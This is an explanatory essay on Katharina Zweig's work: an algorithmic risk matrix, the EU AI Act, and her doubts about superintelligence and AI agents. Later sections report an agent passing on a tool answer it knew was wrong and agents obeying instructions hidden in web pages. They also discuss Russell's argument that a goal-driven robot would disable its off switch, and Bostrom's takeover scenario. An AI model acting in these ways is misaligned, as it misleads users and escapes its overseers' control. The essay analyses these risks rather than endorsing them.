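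Software that scores job applicants can keep someone from getting a job and may disadvantage women or ethnic minorities. Rejected applicants cannot see how the system rated the others, so they have little chance of noticing discrimination. Krafft and colleagues put applicant selection in class 2 because they regard the possible harm as unacceptable but not a threat to anyone's existence. The employer would have to say which characteristics the software uses and let inspectors check its claimed quality.

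If all large employers in an industry buy the same software, an applicant whom it wrongly rejects once will be rejected by all of them. Both harm and dependence then increase, and class 3 becomes appropriate. Similarly, Krafft and Zweig accept car insurance that monitors how customers drive, provided it is checked regularly and customers can still choose an ordinary policy. They say a ban might be necessary if the market changed.

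A right of appeal, by contrast, lowers people's dependence on a system. Some German states assess income tax automatically, and taxpayers cannot choose another tax office, but they can lodge an objection and have a human official review the case. Without this right, the same software would rank higher on the scale of dependence.

### From the Bundestag to the EU AI Act

Zweig was also advising parliament while she and Krafft were working on the matrix. An Enquete-Kommission is a body in which members of the Bundestag and outside experts study a long-term question together. The one on AI had 19 of each. Zweig's lab wanted the handout on the invented hormones to show the commission's members that choosing between mistakes is a question of values. The commission's final report, from autumn 2020, made "human-centred" AI its guiding principle and supported rules that depend on a system's risk.

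The European Union built its AI Act on the same idea. The Act bans a few practices, such as certain forms of social scoring, and sets strict duties for high-risk systems. Some other systems only have to meet transparency rules; chatbots, for example, must make clear that they are machines. Most remaining systems face no special duties. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of turnover (Ziegler-Kiefer, 2025, *Trusted AI*, slides from the law firm reuschlaw).

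Both schemes treat the two examples alike. Clothing recommendations need no special supervision, while scoring job applicants is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, along with credit scoring and several uses in policing and the courts. But the Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose. Hiring software stays on the list even if many companies compete in the market and applicants have a generous appeals procedure. Dependence matters chiefly when the European Commission considers changing the list, because it must then consider whether people can avoid the system and reverse its results. This approach makes it easier for companies to look up their duties, but the law reacts more slowly when a market becomes a monopoly.

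The Act also relies less on outside inspectors than Krafft and Zweig do. Most providers of listed high-risk systems, including hiring software, may assess their own compliance. The matrix requires that an inspector be able to recalculate the quality of any such system in class 2 or above.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in May 2026. Systems on the list, such as applicant scoring, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. In late 2026, rejected applicants still have to rely mainly on data protection and anti-discrimination law.

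### Who should do the checking?

Zweig had once called for a kind of TÜV for algorithms, but in 2019 she and Krafft rejected the idea. A TÜV inspector can approve a car without knowing who will drive it, whereas the risk of a decision system depends on where and how people use it. They instead supported a public agency to enforce transparency duties and carry out some of the checks, with help from consumer organisations and other non-profits. They wanted independent checks because the public otherwise has to rely on what operators say about their own products. They added that openness can benefit a company, since inspectors who lack information have to assume the worst case and may put its system in a higher risk class.

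Companies also sell such expertise. The business directory Implisense associates Trusted AI GmbH, in Otterbach near Kaiserslautern, mainly with algorithms, workshops and development. *KI Projekt Check Up* (2023), a brochure from the consultancy CPC AG offering to review companies' AI projects, lists Krafft as a contact, with a Trusted AI address.

This raises the question of a conflict of interest, most directly for Krafft but also for proposals that he and Zweig wrote together. Experts who sell reviews benefit when the law or public opinion demands more reviews, and they may go easy on a paying client. The matrix itself shows little sign of serving that interest, since it exempts the many harmless systems from regular checks and gives much of the work to public bodies and non-profits. The brochure also promises to help the client's project succeed, which is advice rather than an audit on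 behalf of the public. The two roles would still conflict if the same people advised a company and later certified its system. Financial auditing has strict rules against this, and audits of decision systems would need them too.

### Problems with the grid

Neither harm nor dependence has a unit of measurement. Krafft and Zweig admit that a system's position depends on who is judging, and note that the Chinese government would see far less harm in a citizen score than they do. They suggest workshops in which everyone with a stake in a system agrees on its position. These workshops can reveal hidden disagreements, but the participants may still agree on a wrong estimate, and a large company can send better-prepared people than a group of rejected applicants can.

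Measurement can help with parts of the problem, such as personalisation, but nobody has a comparable test for damage to democracy. Krafft and Zweig put Google's search engine in class 1 because the Datenspende study had found so little personalisation, and they would reconsider if later audits found more.

Coarse grids can also put risks in the wrong order, as the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008. A simple grid might rate harm and likelihood from 0 to 1 and count anything above 0.5 as "high". If one system has a harm of 0.9 and a likelihood of 0.4, its expected harm is 0.36. If another has a harm of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.55, its expected harm is 0.33. The grid rates the second system as more dangerous because both of its values are "high", although its expected harm is lower.

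Krafft and Zweig's matrix cannot even be checked by this kind of multiplication, because it uses the scope for agency loss instead of a probability. Krafft and colleagues chose this because the probabilities are often unknown. They also say that there are no hard thresholds between the classes and that regulators still have to examine each case. This is a reasonable defence of the matrix as a way to decide where to look first. The defence is less helpful once the classes carry legal duties, because a company then needs to know whether its system is in class 1 or class 2.

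General-purpose AI models are harder to fit into the matrix, which was made for systems that turn information about a person into a single number or category. The same language model can recommend a shirt and rank job applicants. One could classify each use separately, so that an employer who ranks applicants with a chatbot would have to meet the duties of class 2. But that employer does not know what data the model learned from, and only the company that trained it could tell them.

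Class 3 creates another problem because it allows only explainable methods. In 2019 Krafft and Zweig wrote that neural networks, the technology behind language models, were not explainable. Applied strictly, their rule would exclude language models from medical diagnosis however well they performed in tests. The later article says only that such a restriction may be necessary.

The EU responded to this problem by giving companies that make general-purpose models separate duties, which have applied since August 2025. These companies have to document their models for the businesses that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold depends on the size of the training run, not on how the model is used, so it departs from the principle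 behind Zweig's matrix. The further duties are also meant to address the risk that people lose control of a very capable model, a concern close to the warnings about superintelligence that she doubts.

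## Her case against superintelligence claims and AI agents

Strong AI means a machine that can do every intellectual task a human can. A superintelligence would far exceed humans in nearly all of these tasks. Zweig covers the subject in "Die Sache mit der starken KI" ("The matter of strong AI"), the last numbered chapter of her 2019 book. It follows a chapter on who actually wants machines to decide about people.

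She returned to the subject after the success of ChatGPT. In *Weiß die KI, dass sie nichts weiß?*, Zweig (2025) states outright that language models do not understand as people do, that nobody should send them out to act in the real world, and that fear of AI has more to do with people than with machines. She is more guarded about superintelligence itself. She reports other people's forecasts in the opening chapters but offers none of her own there, and she does not call for a ban on building superintelligence.

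### A promise from the 1950s

In the 1950s, a group of American researchers applied for funding to study "artificial intelligence", a term they introduced. They believed that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and they expected significant progress if a well-chosen group worked on the problem for one summer. The workshop took place in 1956, according to Merkur's *Wer die Sprachmodelle beherrscht, beherrscht auch die Politik*. Zweig prefers the term "machine learning", according to a short profile by marbet (2024).

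Researchers first tried to keep the promise with hand-written rules. By the 1980s a translation program could contain 50,000 to 80,000 of them. In Zweig's example, such a program still translated a German idiom for "that doesn't suit me at all" as "That does not usually suit me in the stuff." Fixing the error meant finding out which rules to change. Zweig compares this to forbidding a child sweets before lunch, only to hear that chocolate isn't a sweet. She concludes that the 1950s plan had to be abandoned in the 1980s, at least if it relied on people describing the world to the machine.

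That qualification is important because machine learning needs no such description, so the failure of hand-written rules doesn't show how far machine learning can go. It is better evidence that experts misjudge how long progress takes. Zweig also observes that people stop calling something AI once it works, as they did with pocket calculators and chess computers. They could likewise stop calling an ability "understanding" once a machine acquires it.

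### Two camps and a tilde

Over Christmas 2022, Zweig had ChatGPT write a thank-you letter to her daughter's godmother. The draft was good but used "Sie", the formal German word for "you". Zweig asked for the familiar "du", which meant changing every pronoun and the matching verbs. ChatGPT made no mistakes. Zweig writes that if a person had done this, she would say that they had understood her.

Experts disagree about what such results mean. By Zweig's account, a smaller camp considers language models "stochastic parrots" that repeat statistically likely words, while a larger one sees the first signs of thinking. She calls the camps "Nachäffer" (roughly "copycats", from the German for "ape") and "Intelligenzbestien" (brainboxes, literally "intelligence beasts"). She chose words from the animal world because it is also hard to tell understanding from learned behaviour in animals. She places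 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in the larger camp and remarks that he has interests of his own. Altman has said that AI could become superintelligent within a few years, solve the climate problem and discover all the laws of physics.

Zweig takes a position between the camps and has invented a notation to express it. Scientists often use a tilde (~) for "approximately", and she puts it in front of verbs, so that a computer "~understands" an instruction or "~summarises" a text. The tilde means that the machine does some, but not all, of what people expect of one another when they use these words.

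In a November 2025 talk, described in TUM Campus Heilbronn's *Humans Still Call the Shots*, she gave the example of a language model that grades essays. Its output looks like an assessment, she argued, but is based on features such as word choice and sentence length, which have nothing to do with the content. She had already made this objection in "Grade Prediction Is Not Grading", a chapter on the essay-scoring program e-rater that she wrote with Jan Georg Schneider, in Groß and Jordan's collection *KI-Realitäten/AI Realities*. The objection fits e-rater better than a current language model, which processes the whole text and can often point out a contradiction in the argument.

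The tilde lets Zweig acknowledge what machines achieve without describing them as people, but it doesn't show how much a machine has achieved. ChatGPT's thank-you letter and a new mathematical theorem would both get the same sign, although a proof that passes every check is a proof, regardless of who or what found it. The essayist Timm Richter (2025), in *KI*, complains more generally that those who reserve "real" understanding for humans don't explain what "real" means. He adds that people are also biased and opaque. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, calls humans huge analogy machines that are much less rational than they thought, in a passage quoted by Koch (2026) in *Kooperieren mit KI-Agenten*.

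Zweig also chooses her word for a model's false statements carefully. Most people call them hallucinations, but she follows the psychologist Alessia McGowan and colleagues, who point out that a hallucination is a disorder of perception. They suggest "confabulation", which in psychology means inventing something and believing it at that moment. ChatGPT, for instance, described the Australian politician Brian Hood as a convicted criminal, when he had in fact exposed the corruption. It also gave the American lawyer Steven Schwartz court cases that did not exist, and his firm was fined 5,000 dollars. The new word correctly places the fault in the production of language. But a patient who confabulates believes the story, and Zweig does not attribute beliefs to language models, so her own term arguably needs a tilde as well.

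### Octopus, kiwis and long multiplication

A language model calculates which word is likely to come next, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. Zweig calls this the Münchhausen trick, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. She uses a thought experiment and several tests to show what such a process might lack.

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the thought experiment in 2020. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, although it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. The octopus handles small talk well, but then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks.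 The octopus cannot work out an answer, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with any object. Bender and Koller conclude that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of language alone. Researchers call the missing connection the grounding problem.

The bear example is outdated. Bender and Koller put the question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got nonsense, but later chatbots answer it sensibly. Many models now also learn from images and sound. In an OpenAI video, ChatGPT-4o used a phone camera to help a blind man hail a taxi, which Zweig herself calls extremely impressive. Still, models remain weakest at tasks that require vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

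Zweig opens her chapter on what language models "cannot do today" by asking who knows the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer. He is the actor Tom Cruise. Lukas Berglund and colleagues used this example in their 2023 paper on the "reversal curse". GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but could name the celebrity when given the parent in only 33%. A model trained on the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" learns to continue a text about Cruise's mother. It does not automatically learn to continue one about Pfeiffer's son, whereas a person who understands the sentence can infer both.

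However, models could reverse such a statement when it was part of the question, so they did not lack the logic. They had trouble recalling learned facts in the opposite direction, as people do when they try to recite the alphabet backwards. The Pfeiffer question no longer works as a test, because many articles about the reversal curse contain the answer and current chatbots can search the web.

Altered puzzles are a better way to distinguish memory from reasoning. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185.

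Kelly and colleagues tested current models for a similar weakness. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%. Altered questions still cause mistakes, but far fewer than one would expect from a system that only repeats what it has read.

Long multiplication was another known weakness. In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. This is difficult partly because a model that answers at once has to write the first digit of the result first. To multiply 347 by 286, a pupil adds 69,400, 27,760 and 2,082 and gets 99,242. The model has to write the first 9 before it has written down any of those numbers, although a slightly larger total would start with a 1. It does much better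 if it writes out the intermediate steps first (chain-of-thought). Current models routinely do this or run a small program, so multiplication on this scale is no longer a limit of the systems people use.

### Proofs that nobody could copy

The book also has a chapter on parsimony, the rule that scientists should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the observations. If a model solves a famous puzzle but fails when someone changes a detail, the simplest explanation is that it has memorized the solution. In 2025 this was a reasonable argument against reading too much into the models' successes.

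Mathematical results from 2026 have made the argument much weaker. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (*OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, The Decoder, May 2026). In July Koch collected similar accounts from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote about an open problem that Anthropic's Claude had solved, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who wrote about PhD-level work by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

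The models could not have memorized these solutions, because nobody had found them before. Even the simplest explanation now has to include an ability to construct long, correct arguments that are new, though it does not have to include experience or a feeling of understanding. Zweig can therefore still say that machines do not understand as people do, but this claim is much less useful for predicting which tasks a machine will fail at than it once seemed.

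### No credit card for the agent

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks for its user. Zweig gives the example of booking a trip to Iceland, where the user provides the dates and the agent determines what the trip requires, then makes the bookings one after another. She strongly advises against giving the agent a credit card. She argues that users could trust it only if it understood them and thought about the task, and that language models can do neither in the human sense.

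The weak point is the idea that trust requires understanding. Zweig herself holds that if a system's decisions can be checked, people can test it without knowing how it works, and in Heilbronn she advised her audience to "only use AI systems whose quality you can verify." By this standard, people could come to trust an agent because of its record. Anyone can check whether it booked the right flight on the right day. It is harder to check whether it chose a hotel the traveller would have liked, and here understanding what the traveller wants would help.

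AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Programming suits them because they can run the code and correct their mistakes. Results in other office work are more mixed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and communications. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Models tended to stick with their first attempt and preferred their own output to better human work.

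Small error rates also add up over a long task. Suppose arranging a trip takes 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 97% of the time, errors are independent and a single error ruins the trip. The chance of success is then 0.97^20, or about 54%. If the agent corrects four out of five errors, its success rate per step rises to 99.4% and the chance of success for the whole trip to about 89%. That is good enough for a draft itinerary, but not for irreversible payments.

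Checking only helps if the agent acts on what it finds. An interview in Max Planck Forschung (2026) describes a model that detected an error in a tool's answer but still passed the answer on to the user. Strangers can also hide instructions in a web page, which an agent may follow as if they came from its user. This risk is a better reason to withhold a credit card from an agent than its lack of humanlike understanding, and it applies even to an agent that plans very well.

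Zweig's other example of a failure is a complaint bot that asked for her phone number and insisted on the American format. When she explained that European numbers are different, it told her to enter the last ten digits. She uses such cases to warn against badly made software and the misuse of good software. The bot's designers had forgotten about European customers, so the case is less relevant to the limits of language models in general.

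*Agentic AI*, a podcast episode by Germany's federal office for IT security (BSI), instead compares an agent to an intern whose work someone checks. For the trip to Iceland, the agent could do the research and fill in the forms, and the traveller would approve each payment. This keeps most of the benefit and is compatible with Zweig's main concern, because a person still decides and answers for the result.

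### Who is afraid of superintelligence?

Zweig also discusses the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of technology, called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter's first signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. She replies that people have considered AI dangerous for decades, and that this "has more to do with us as humans" than with the systems. She notes that reports of language models being too dangerous to publish appeared long before GPT-4.

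In Heilbronn she rejected the fear that AI will "kill us humans or take away our jobs". She expects new jobs to appear and companies to automate less of the existing work than people think. In an earlier Deutsche Bank interview, *In critical areas, AI does not work today*, she said the biggest danger she saw was faked recordings of people saying things they never said. She also called AI "nothing more than a tool".

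Past false alarms are a reason to examine a new warning carefully, but they cannot establish whether it is right. GPT-2 was harmless by today's standards, but a system able to prove new theorems may not be.

Zweig also describes the danger differently from the researchers who warn of it. She writes that a machine able to do everything humans can would presumably need consciousness, and that Hinton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others are warning of such systems. Russell rejects this link in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), where he says that competence matters, not consciousness. His example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If someone will switch it off on the way one time in ten, and nothing else can go wrong, the robot succeeds 90% of the time, or 100% if it first disables its off switch. A machine that only maximises its success will disable the switch, even if it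 has no will to live and does not know why people like coffee.

In *Superintelligenz*, Bostrom considers what happens when such a machine is also much more capable than people. Humanity's future might then depend on the machine, as the future of gorillas now depends on humans. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says in acTVism's *Forscher warnt* (2025) that the danger is building machines smarter than ourselves without knowing what we are doing.

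None of these arguments requires a machine to understand in the human sense. Zweig's worry about agents resembles Russell's, since both concern a system that pursues a task its user did not quite intend. Zweig and Russell differ mainly over how capable such systems will become. An agent that fails at every third booking is unlikely to escape human control, but this is reassuring only while the failure rate stays high, and it has been falling quickly.

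Others share Zweig's doubts for different reasons. The Austrian researcher Sarah Spiekermann argues in Profil's *Sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert?* (2025) that people who warn about AI, including Hinton, rely on a partly refuted theory that the brain works like a neural network. This objection is weak against Russell, whose coffee robot argument doesn't depend on a theory of the brain. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?*, AI companies are not very close to building systems that could threaten humanity, but will eventually have to deal with the risk if they want to build superintelligence. The results of 2026 count against this claim about timing more than they count against a claim about understanding.

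Other critics ask who benefits from the warnings. In an interview with Bergt (2026), *KI-Forscherin Theresa Züger*, the AI researcher Theresa Züger says that technology bosses who talk about the end of humanity want to shift responsibility away from themselves. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) contains a harsher version, in which the threat serves mainly to distract from the concentration of computing power in a few companies. Such motives may explain why executives give these warnings, but they explain less about why Bengio and Russell, who are university researchers, do so. Whether a warning is true also does not depend on why someone gives it.

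Zweig's 2026 statements are closest to Züger's. In the SAATKORN podcast episode *How Dangerous Is AI in Recruiting*, she says that people "just interpret intelligence into" the machine. The host sums up her message as a warning that the real risk is people's willingness to hand over responsibility for complex decisions. According to the English show notes, she is also convinced that the hype about language models will collapse, harming more valuable kinds of AI, while the German version says only that the hype might not last. Even a collapse would not settle the dispute about what the models can do. Many internet companies failed after 2000 because investors had paid too much for them, but the internet kept growing.
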